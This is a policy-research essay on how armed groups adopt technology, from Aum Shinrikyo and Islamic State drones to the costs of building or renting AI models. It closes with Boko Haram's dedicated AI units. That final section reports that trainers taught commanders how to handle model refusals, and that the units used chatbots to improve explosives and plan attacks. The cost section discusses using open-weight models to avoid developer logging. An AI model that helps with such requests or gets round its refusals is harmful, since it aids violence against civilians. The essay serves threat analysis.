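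In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA found a hidden affordance in a small mechanical timer that a Swiss company sold to remind motorists when their parking was about to run out. The timer was also an extremely cheap and reliable way to time bombs, and the IRA used it often. It was a small innovation compared with the aircraft carrier, but bombs that used it killed people for years. The IRA already knew how to make bombs, and the timer removed one source of failure without requiring new recruits, an outside teacher or any change in the group's structure.

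A group's beliefs also affect which uses of a technology it notices and which it feels free to adopt. Salafi jihadists generally regard technology as morally neutral, whoever invented it, according to research that Broekaert and Clarke summarise. Violent racists tend to distrust technology companies and prefer tools that their own movement has made. In Islamic State, new methods often started with fighters or supporters, and the official magazines endorsed them after they had worked. The leadership's published doctrine can therefore lag behind what members are doing.

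### From early failure to regular use

Traits of a technology don't show how long a group will take to master it. Gartenstein-Ross, Jones and Shear, in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, describe a curve that violent groups tend to follow when they adapt a consumer technology. It has four stages:

1. Early adoption: the group tries the technology and mostly fails or does badly.
2. Iteration: the companies that sell the technology keep improving it for their customers, and the group improves its own methods alongside them.
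3. Breakthrough: the group's success rate rises sharply.
4. Competition: companies, governments and others develop countermeasures, the group adapts to them, and the outcome is uncertain.

A group's clumsy first attempts are a poor guide to what it will do later. Broekaert and Clarke, who use the same curve, suggest treating an early failure as part of learning.

The curve depends mostly on its second stage. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* attributes the improvements in that stage to the company, not the group, so terrorists benefit from research they could never afford. The curve should therefore apply only to products that ordinary customers want improved, such as drones, messaging apps and commercial AI models. It should not apply to nerve agents, because no company sells them and makes them easier to use each year.

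The evidence for the curve is also limited, and comes mainly from two detailed case studies of technologies that violent groups did adopt. A study of successes will always find early failure followed by a breakthrough, and it can't show how many groups failed early and gave up.

A group gains mostly tacit knowledge between its first failure and its breakthrough. Brian Jackson, who led the research for RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), distinguished this from explicit knowledge, which people can write down. Someone printing a 3D gun can get explicit knowledge from a manual, but needs tacit knowledge to sense why the last three prints cracked. Successful innovation takes both. According to the National Institute of Justice (2005), the companion volume of case studies covers five very different organisations, including Hezbollah, the Provisional IRA and Aum Shinrikyo.

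Michael Kenney, another researcher on terrorist learning, went further, arguing that groups learn by doing because practical experience is far more valuable than abstract technical knowledge. This makes the risk of testing a more serious obstacle. A group can read a manual in private, but practice takes time, space and materials, and may attract attention.

### Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and money

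Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had most of the resources that armed groups lack. It grew out of a yoga studio founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and about two dozen properties, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, though most of them were young and inexperienced.

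Rosenau (2001) asked in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* why a group with such resources and such dedicated staff had failed. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) gave a fuller answer in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Their project, led by former US navy secretary Richard Danzig, drew on interviews with former leaders of the cult and letters from them. Some of these leaders were on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of the project and later drew lessons from it.

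Shoko Asahara, the leader of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, had predicted an apocalypse for years. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary election and won almost no votes, which seems to have persuaded him to bring the apocalypse about. He ordered his followers to make botulinum toxin because one of them had told him it was the most potent poison. Members sprayed large amounts of what they had produced near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the authorities didn't notice the attacks.

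That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. In 1992 it tried again, this time with anthrax, and failed again. Neighbours complained about the smell from one release. The police took samples but did not test them until after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

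Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained a harmful form of either agent. Even if it had, he argues, the cult would have faced several more obstacles to a successful attack. The head of the biological programme had trained in veterinary medicine and virology but lacked tacit knowledge of how to work with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the study came out, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought making chemical weapons was more like following a recipe, at least for somebody with the right training.

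Aum killed people with the nerve agent sarin more than once, and its attack on the subway in March 1995 killed 12 and injured more than 1,000, according to NDU Press (2018). But the cult had trouble running the plant it had built to make sarin in almost military quantities, and in autumn 1994 it tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers.

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory implies that Aum was a promising adopter. The cult was rich and only a few years old, and it had no established way of fighting to protect. It failed with biological weapons anyway, which suggests that know-how matters separately from money and a flexible organisation. Al-Qaeda could visit Hezbollah to learn suicide bombing, but no armed group had mastered biological weapons and could teach Aum, and the states that had worked on them were not sharing their knowledge.

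Aum kept trying for years after its first failures, which is also evidence against the view that failure makes terrorists cautious. This may be partly because the cult expected the world to end and had no public support to lose. CSIS considers cults and nihilistic individuals more dangerous than ordinary terrorist groups in this respect, since most groups have supporters they don't want to poison. The Japanese police also mostly left the cult alone, which Bleek argues emboldened it.

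It is uncertain how far the case generalises, and Bleek warns against drawing much from a single, very strange group. Aum had a short attention span and gave technical problems little thought, so a more patient organisation might do better with the same money. Asahara, however, came to believe that American officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

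### Al-Qaeda's unconventional weapons

Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s. It developed chemical devices that might have worked, but it never built a serious capability it could use in operations. Over the same period, it planned and carried out the September 11 attacks with hijacked airliners.

*Jihadists’ Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which compares al-Qaeda's programme with Islamic State's, proposes that use of such weapons depends on three levels of an organisation. Leaders must want the weapons, mid-level members must acquire the materials, and lower-level members must have the technical skill.

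A plot built on familiar methods is easier to staff. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who devised the September 11 attacks, was never formally a member of al-Qaeda. Broekaert and Clarke describe him as a kind of free agent who lent his expertise to jihadist groups. Al-Qaeda could adopt an outsider's plan because it mainly required money and committed people, and the group had both.

Harmouch (2026) argues that the technical barriers that once confined weapons of mass destruction to states are eroding, and that the operating environment is now far more permissive. Al-Qaeda's history is not enough to show whether this is right. Its leaders were willing to invest in these weapons decades ago and got little for it, so their intentions alone are weak evidence of a coming attack. Harmouch's argument depends on how far the barriers have fallen. CSIS accepts that AI could help with some of the scientific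 problems, but still considers the need for laboratories, materials and tacit knowledge a major constraint.

### Islamic State's vehicle bombs

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, used suicide car bombs on an almost industrial scale. It claimed 815 such attacks in a single year, which SOFREP calls the most by any group. Its members tried vehicles ranging from scooters to bulldozers and tanks. *Defeat by Annihilation* (Knights and Mello, 2017) describes an intense "drip-feed" of vehicle bombs into the battles for the strongpoints that protected Mosul, the group's main city in Iraq.

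Islamic State learned from its suicide attacks between 2014 and 2017, even though each driver died with whatever the mission had taught them. *Under the Hood* (Tveteraas, 2024) explains how, using interviews from Mosul and Baghdad and the group's internal documents. The group kept its support, coordination and production staff in place as far as it could. They collected and stored information from each operation and used it to change the next design, which kept the knowledge in the workshops and made the drivers replaceable.

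This arrangement depended on the workshop staff staying alive. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the quality of the bombs fell and the attacks killed fewer people. Broekaert and Clarke attribute the decline mainly to the deaths of skilled engineers, whose tacit knowledge was lost. How much of the decline their deaths explain is uncertain, because the besieged group was presumably also running short of materials and working space. But if written designs were enough, a weapon that Islamic State had built hundreds of times should have been easy to reproduce.

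### Islamic State's drones

In early October 2016, a downed Islamic State drone exploded in Iraq, killing two Kurdish fighters and wounding two French commandos. The World (2016) reported that it wasn't clear whether the drone was booby-trapped or someone had set it off deliberately. By then the group had been flying drones for some time, at first to film propaganda.

Broekaert and Clarke summarise a study by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Emil Archambault, who identified four ways in which Islamic State's drone programme was new. The group used drones as flying artillery, dropping explosives from them. It also used drones to watch targets during artillery or vehicle-bomb attacks. It made drones a central part of its propaganda. It built the programme without a state sponsor, by adapting and assembling equipment itself.

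Many analysts had not taken the danger of terrorist drones seriously. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, one of the researchers behind the four-stage curve, admitted that he was among them. They had expected terrorists to use drones as the United States did, and American air power to shoot those drones down. Instead of trying to copy the Predator, the large American attack drone, Islamic State used much smaller aircraft that were good enough for what it wanted.

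Of these cases, drones fit the four-stage curve best. Companies were improving small drones for hobbyists and film-makers, and Islamic State could use each better model. Drones also fit both lists of traits well, since they are cheap, portable and sold to the public.

Broekaert and Clarke note that terrorists have not yet used self-driving cars to deliver bombs. Analysts have discussed the possibility for years, and in 2018 a Finnish security company reported "concrete evidence" that Islamic State was considering it. At the time, the cars were neither mature nor easy to buy. Islamic State also didn't need them, because it had hundreds of people willing to drive.

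### Which groups seek unconventional weapons

Case studies can't show what separates the few groups that try chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the many that don't, so several researchers have turned to databases that cover far more groups. Attacks with these weapons are very rare, accounting for only 433 (0.24 per cent) of the 181,691 attacks that the Global Terrorism Database recorded between 1970 and 2017 (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, *Breaking taboos*, 2023). A separate database of unconventional weapons lists 517 cases of pursuit between 1990 and 2017, 224 of which led to use.

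*Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) was one of the first statistical studies with worldwide data on which terrorist organisations decide to pursue unconventional weapons. Organisations with allies were more likely to do so, as were those based in authoritarian countries with relatively strong connections to the global economy and society. Religious ideology, which earlier qualitative work had blamed, had no significant relationship with the decision.

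The result on allies resembles Horowitz's finding that groups with links to earlier adopters were more likely to take up suicide bombing. It has the same weakness, since a group may look for allies only after it has decided to seek such weapons.

Asal and colleagues returned to the question in 2023 with data that followed 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012. They added information on how the groups behaved, whereas the earlier study had concentrated on structure and surroundings. Groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use unconventional weapons. The researchers interpret such attacks as a sign that a group is willing to break accepted rules to shock people. This is plausible, though an attack on a shrine could also reflect a group's religious aims or a local feud.

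Wesley McCann reached a different conclusion about religion in his 2021 article *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He built a new database and ran logistic regressions on several subsets of it to estimate how each factor changes the odds that an actor pursues these weapons. The strongest predictors were being an individual, following an Islamic ideology, and living in a country with little ethnic division.

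The conflict with the 2012 result may come partly from who is in the data. START's *Data Collection Methodology*, from the University of Maryland research centre behind several of these databases, sets out the rules for BAAD2, a data set that covers organisations and excludes individuals. A study of organisations can't detect that lone actors are the most likely to try, and the role of ideology may differ between a lone actor and a group with a command structure and a public to consider.

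These studies also mostly measure whether someone pursued such weapons, which is much easier than using them successfully, so they come closer to measuring motive than capacity. A loner who orders a toxic chemical and gets arrested counts as a case of pursuit, just as Aum does. So McCann's result doesn't mean that individuals are the most capable of using these weapons, and the long list of failures suggests that most of those who try are not capable. According to NDU Press, even the cases that came closest to mass casualties leave doubts about what the perpetrators intended or how many people they harmed.

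### The attempts that left no record

All of these conclusions depend on what people noticed and recorded. The Global Terrorism Database counts attacks, so it omits plots that never became attacks. Asal and colleagues cite estimates of 40 cases in which non-state actors pursued radiological material and more than 60 serious attacks or plots against nuclear facilities. The database also omits some attacks that took place. It lists only one by the East Turkestan Liberation Organization, a separatist group that carried out almost two dozen chemical attacks in the late 1990s.

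Aum shows how easily a major failure can escape notice. Its biological attacks harmed nobody, and the authorities didn't recognise them as attacks. Even after the arrests in 1995, Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had caused casualties. Bleek writes that nobody seems to have questioned the key members in any detail about the biological programme until Danzig's team did, well over a decade later. If the cult had stopped before it used sarin, its biological weapons programme, the largest known by a non-state group, might still be secret. A group that discussed such a weapon for a month and dropped the idea would leave even less evidence.

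A data set's inclusion rules can introduce another bias. BAAD2 includes an organisation if it carried out a terrorist attack, caused at least 25 battle deaths in an insurgency, or pursued an unconventional weapon. Some groups could therefore be in the data only because they pursued such a weapon, while similar groups that did none of these things are left out. This can make pursuing these weapons look more common than it was and distort its relationship with the groups' other features.

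The attack figures show what groups adopted, not what they tried, so groups probably experiment more than the figures suggest. Because failed experiments are missing from the record, the success rate of experiments is probably lower than it looks, and the climb from early failure to breakthrough is less typical than the four-stage curve implies. The finding that guns and simple bombs dominate is fairly safe, since it concerns attacks that took place and discovering many more abandoned projects would not change it.

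## The costs of building, renting and adapting a model

Cost and difficulty kept most armed groups away from unconventional weapons. Building an AI model can be just as expensive and difficult, but using an existing service takes only an account, a few dollars and a browser. An actor that can afford more than one route has to choose between them.

### Comparing two routes

The choice resembles the one between buying a printing press and paying a printer. A press costs a lot before it produces a single page, and after that each page is cheap, so it pays only for somebody with a lot to print. For any route to AI:

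net value = N × (v − c) − F − R

- N is the number of times the actor uses the model.
- v is the value of one use, compared with the method the actor would otherwise have used.
- c is the marginal cost, or what each further use costs.
- F is the fixed cost, or what the actor must spend before the first use, including staff and set-up.
- R is the expected loss from detection or a closed account (the probability that it happens multiplied by the damage it would do).

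If a fraudster earns $50 from an average victim today and would earn $52 with help from AI, v is $2, not $52.

Suppose route A has a high fixed cost and route B a low one. They are equally good when

N × (v_A − c_A) − F_A − R_A = N × (v_B − c_B) − F_B − R_B

Collecting the terms that contain N on one side gives the break-even number of uses:

N = (F_A + R_A − F_B − R_B) ÷ ((v_A − c_A) − (v_B − c_B))

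The numerator is the extra upfront cost of A, and the denominator is the extra gain from A per use. If A costs more up front and is no better per use, no number of uses will recover the difference. The result only ranks the two routes, and an actor with little use for AI may be better off with neither.

Suppose A costs $100 million up front and B costs $10,000, R is the same for both, and A yields $10 more per use. A breaks even with B after $99,990,000 ÷ $10, or just under ten million, uses. That is about 9,100 uses a day over three years. A fraud ring might well send that many messages, but it is hard to believe that training its own model would earn it $10 more per message. A government that screens a whole population's messages could reach ten million uses in a day.

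### What builders pay

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. It based this on about 246 million hours of work by H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at a rental price of roughly $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The run also consumed 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at the prices Epoch assumes, so the chips account for most of the cost. These figures are approximate because xAI's public statements are often vague. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though its list can include only runs whose size outsiders can estimate.

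Epoch AI found in 2024 that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, while hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. The staff share may have changed but probably remains below half. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that summarises newer Epoch figures, reports that staff and other non-compute costs were less than half of total spending at Anthropic and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

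Developers also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with less than 10 per cent of that going on the final training runs of models it released. The share was about 23 per cent at MiniMax and about 12 per cent at Z.ai, both of which disclosed their spending when they went public.

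A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip many of their failed experiments and so spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. That pattern holds for MiniMax but not Z.ai. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it comes from only three companies. Still, MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese firms, built respectable models on a small fraction of OpenAI's budget.

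These figures can replace the invented $100 million in the illustration. B's $10,000 is now too small to affect the result.

| What A pays for | Fixed cost | Break-even uses if A yields $10 more per use | Break-even uses if A yields $1,000 more per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's research compute over a year | $141 million | 14 million | 141,000 |
| Z.ai's research compute over a year | $216 million | 22 million | 216,000 |
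| The final training run of Grok 4 | $490 million | 49 million | 490,000 |
| OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | $5 billion | 500 million | 5 million |

All four rows leave out staff costs, so the real thresholds are higher. The rows also assume that the builder ends up with a better model than it could have rented, which is far from certain for anyone but the leading companies.

Builders who want their own machines need much more money at the start. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus, the xAI supercomputer on which Grok 4 was trained, contained over $7 billion of hardware by June 2025. A typical one-gigawatt data centre now costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An owner can use the same chips for the next model or to serve customers, so one training run accounts for only part of the cost, but the owner has to find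 the money first. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion.

### What everyone else pays

The big chatbot companies charge about $20 a month for a standard subscription and up to about $200 for heavy use. Subscribers pay nothing extra per question until they reach their plan's usage limit. Customers who connect their own software to a model usually pay by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word.

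An actor can rent chips to run an open-weight model. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At that price, an eight-chip server, which is enough for a fairly large model, costs $12 to $24 an hour, or about $105,000 to $210,000 for a full year. Buying is more expensive at first, since a single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A gaming graphics card is far cheaper, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on such cards matched the performance of frontier models within about a year of their release.

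Renting chips to fine-tune a model costs little. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of training by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the speed the chips actually achieve, then multiplying the hours by the rental price. For example, fine-tuning an open model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A chip of the kind they describe, working at 15 to 35 per cent of its top speed, would need between 34 and 79 hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that comes to roughly $50 to $240. Ten failed attempts would still cost less than a month of an engineer's salary, so for this route F consists mostly of a skilled person and suitable data.

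### Why anyone runs their own model

A private server is hard to justify on price alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna can answer a graduate-level science question for about $0.0004, according to Epoch research cited in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). If a gang rented a server that answered equally well and had no costs beyond the rent, the gang would need to ask between 260 million and 530 million questions a year before the server became cheaper than Luna. For long tasks that cost $1 each on a closed model, the threshold would be 105,000 to 210,000 tasks a year, which is still a lot for a small group.

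A gang could instead pay a hosting company to run an open model for it. In a July 2026 comparison by the investor Tunguz, the median leading open-weight model was only about 15 per cent cheaper to rent than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the cheapest was about 90 per cent cheaper.

R can reverse this result. If the gang sees a one-in-ten chance that a closed service's records will lead to arrests, and the arrests would cost it $2.5 million, its expected loss is $250,000, more than a year's rent for the server. If the server carried no such risk, renting it would cost less than using the closed service from the first use. In practice, the company that rents out the server also has payment details and logs, so some risk remains. Owning the machine would avoid those records, but the police may still find it.

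Treating R as a single sum is also a simplification. Each request to a closed service gives the developer another chance to notice misuse, so part of R grows with the number of requests and belongs in c. Renting is therefore most attractive to people who need only a few answers, and less attractive to an organisation that would send thousands of suspicious requests.

Tabarrok suggests that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This is a good argument about ordinary customers, who compare price and quality. But someone who downloads a model so that no company can record their use or close their account still has that reason when closed models get cheaper.

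### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score at each date since 2023 on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries fell. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question.

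Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between companies. The rate depended heavily on a model's score on GPQA Diamond. Models in the highest band became 31 times cheaper in a year, and those in the lowest band only 1.7 times. Roodman's data show much the same pattern, according to 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research. The cost of a newly reached capability drops by about 66 per cent a quarter, and the decline slows after two years.

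So if only price keeps an actor from a new capability, it probably won't for long. Developers may train models to do well on these particular tests, though, and three years is a short record. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) adds that providers with spare capacity have been selling below marginal cost to win customers, which they may not do forever. Ending these discounts would affect subscribers more than people who have already downloaded a model.

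However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running whichever model was at the frontier rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because newer models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this burden will last, since training models to reason improves them mainly by letting them use longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability level falls fast. These claims can both be right, because an actor that always needs the strongest model will keep paying more, while one whose task stays the same will pay less.

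Users have to keep switching to newer models to benefit from falling prices, though. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares the posted prices of thousands of models between January 2025 and July 2026 and finds that the average price rose slightly. Quality-adjusted prices fell only because new models offered more for about the same money. A gang that fine-tunes one open model and builds its tools around it gets little of this benefit unless it repeats the work on a newer one. If it keeps the old model, it gains mainly from cheaper hardware, which improves by a factor of only about 1.3 a year according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

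### When it pays to wait

Training a model of a given capability also gets cheaper, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute required falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about tenfold, from individual cases ranging from twofold to 400-fold, but describes its method as "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a fall of about sixtyfold a year for developers who are catching up.

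Applied to the $490 million for Grok 4, and assuming that chips cost the same to rent, Epoch's range gives these figures for matching the model later:

| Annual fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $245 million | $123 million |
| Tenfold | $49 million | $4.9 million |
| Fiftyfold | $9.8 million | $0.2 million |

If the cost of building a model falls tenfold in a year, an actor that waits a year saves $441 million. It can rent a model in the meantime, so it loses only the extra value its own model would have provided. If that extra value is $10 per use, waiting is worthwhile unless the actor expects more than 44 million uses during the year. Hardly any criminal or armed groups would expect that many, and only some states would.

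The bottom row may overstate the savings. Much of the measured progress seems to come from better training data, including data produced by stronger models, so a follower can save this much only while somebody else pays to stay ahead. Some improvements also work better at large scale. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one level of compute and 26 times as efficient at a level thirty times higher. Someone with a small budget may therefore gain less than the averages imply, and their salary costs will not fall tenfold a year.

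Even leading developers have a reason to delay training, because chips and methods keep improving. Epoch AI has used these improvements to estimate the longest sensible training run, beyond which a developer would finish sooner by starting later. In Epoch AI's conversation about AI in 2040, one speaker cites this, along with the rush to release products, as a reason training runs are unlikely to get longer. A state in an arms race may not be able to wait, because a cheap model in two years is no help if a rival uses an expensive one first.

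How long an advantage lasts also depends on the task. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget, assuming both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that if performance has an upper limit, the gap between the two eventually closes. Without a limit, it closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (with some conditions on the shape of the curve). In one of their examples, a software engineer who wants short tasks done correctly will in time hardly notice the difference between the two developers' models, while an engineer who wants to hand over ever longer tasks will always prefer the frontier model.

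The same goes for harmful uses. There is a limit to how well a ransom note can be translated, so the extortionist can wait for a cheap model. A state hacker who has to find a software flaw before the defenders' AI does is in a contest with no obvious limit, and by the time the attacker's model is cheap, the defenders will have it too. But the proof concerns the long run and doesn't show how many years the extortionist would have to wait.

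Waiting looks even better because a finished model loses its lead quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96 per cent in a year, mostly because rivals released newer models. The market grew about twelvefold over the same period, so a typical model still on sale earned about as much in dollars as before.

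A secret police force doesn't sell its model, and the model will sort intercepted messages as well in its third year as on its first day. But the advantage of building a model over renting or downloading one shrinks with time. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. If a builder's lead lasted only that long, the builder would have to fit its 49 million uses into four months, or about 400,000 a day.

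### What the formula leaves out

An actor may be unable to afford an investment that would return more than it costs. The highest band on the budget scale that Zhang proposes for threat actors begins at $10 million, about a fiftieth of the price of Grok 4's final training run, and a gang can't borrow the difference from a bank. Most non-state actors therefore can't choose between building and renting a model.

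Money also buys some parts of F faster than others. An actor can rent a server the same day, but changing who does what, training people and getting commanders to trust the results takes months or years, whatever the budget. This organisational capital may be the larger part of the cost for a group that wants to use AI in its daily work. There is also a weaker case for waiting until models are cheap, because a group that waits may have nobody who knows how to use them, while one that has practised with poor models can switch to a good one.

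Secrecy makes nearly everything more expensive. An actor in hiding may need false identities to rent chips and intermediaries to pay for them, which raises F. It may have to run a model on its own slow hardware, which raises c, and let only a few trusted members use it, which lowers N. A large training run is very hard to conceal because it uses so much electricity. If Grok 4's electricity use had been spread evenly over a hundred days, the site would have drawn about 130 megawatts. Renting a chatbot under a false name is much easier to hide, so secrecy widens the cost gap between training a large model and the cheaper routes.

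The formula can miss a state's main reason to build. A government may want a national model for prestige, as it might want a national airline, and that prestige doesn't depend on how often officials use the model. Fear of dependence is easier to include, as part of R, the term for renting. Suppose a ministry sees a one-in-ten chance that a foreign supplier will cut it off in a crisis, causing $5 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500 million, slightly more than the cost of Grok 4's run, so a model that otherwise loses money could still be sensible insurance. But a state that has to import its chips would still depend on foreign suppliers and export rules.

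A single catastrophic attack is the opposite case from mass surveillance, because N is one and v may be enormous, so averages over many uses are no guide. An apocalyptic cult like Aum Shinrikyo might have valued success so highly that no cost would have deterred it. Even so, the choice of route depends on how much more likely one makes the attack to succeed than another. Suppose attackers would pay $10 billion for certain success. If building their own model raised the probability of success by one percentage point over using a downloaded one, it would be worth $100 million to them, far less than a frontier training run costs. A $20 subscription that raised the probability by the same amount over using no AI would also be worth $100 million, and even the poorest attacker could afford it.

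## How armed groups learn to use AI

Almost any armed group can afford a $20 AI subscription, so price doesn't explain why some groups get more out of it than others. A group also needs people who know what to ask, devices and connections that don't reveal its location, and commanders who will act on the answers. The most detailed evidence on how a group acquires these comes from Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram.

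### Boko Haram's trainers and AI units

Boko Haram's two factions fight each other as well as the Nigerian army. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) is a branch of Islamic State, and the other faction is known as JAS, the initials of the movement's Arabic name. Juelich interviewed former members of both for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. All 57 interviews with 27 former members took place face to face. Although she had worked on the group for almost a decade, she still needed "a lot of trust building" before people would talk, she said in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

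Published accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026, which should settle the matter. The Washington Examiner also gives 2025 and 2026. The earlier dates may be the years the interviewees were describing. Even the latest interviews predate today's models, so they cover only weaker ones.

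Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign jihadists, some of them linked to Islamic State, came to their camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders to use AI. According to HSToday's summary of the findings, the trainers provided laptops, set up accounts, taught commanders how to prompt the models and what to do when a model refused a request, and helped with problems afterwards. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. Gathering so many of them in one place risked an air strike, so whoever called the meeting must have thought the subject important. Former JAS members also described training, from different jihadist contacts.

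Both factions then set up the dedicated units. Their members work behind the front line, where they query the models, turn the answers into advice for the chain of command and train other commanders. They also manage accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Ordinary fighters generally can't use the tools. A fighter with a question passes it to a commander or a member of the unit, who asks the model and sends the answer back. Small Wars Journal reports that leaders limit access to certain ranks and to trained operators they trust, to keep control over how people use AI. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich stresses that the use of AI goes well beyond "some individual commanders who became aware of AI".

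The factions used AI at every stage of an operation. Before an attack, they asked for help identifying captured equipment, repairing weapons, improving explosives and planning. During operations they asked about changing tactics, and afterwards they used AI to review what had gone wrong. One former fighter said his group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60. He said the group learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense.

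### What the units cost the group

Boko Haram paid little for AI itself, perhaps a few subscriptions and some laptops. It put far more effort into running courses, creating new posts, making rules about who could use the tools and setting up a procedure for handling questions. In Horowitz's terms, adopting AI required organisational capital more than money, and both factions apparently had enough of it within two or three years.

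Boko Haram has been fighting the Nigerian state since 2009, so neither faction looks like the young, flexible adopter that the theory favours. The group may have changed easily because the new arrangement suits its commanders. Questions pass through them or their specialists, so AI adds to their authority without making anyone's skills worthless. A tool that let every fighter plan his own raid might have met more resistance.

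Horowitz's finding about links between groups fits this case better. Al-Qaeda had to send its people to Hezbollah to learn about suicide bombing, whereas Boko Haram's teachers came to its camps. Juelich thinks groups now share knowledge about AI through the same channels they have long used to share weapons skills, battlefield tactics and experience with drones. As with suicide bombing, a group may look for a teacher only after it has decided to adopt AI. But according to The Decoder, Islamic State has reportedly offered this kind of training since 2023, which suggests that some of the initiative came from the teachers. JAS found teachers even though it isn't part of Islamic State, so orders from above can't fully explain adoption.

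People can learn to use a chatbot without an instructor, so the foreign trainers were probably most useful for related tasks, such as paying for accounts from a war zone, keeping them secret, dealing with refusals and judging which answers to believe. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which commanders could pick up more easily from somebody who had done it before. A group without such contacts would probably take longer to reach the same point, though perhaps not much longer, since ordinary users learn most of these things by themselves.

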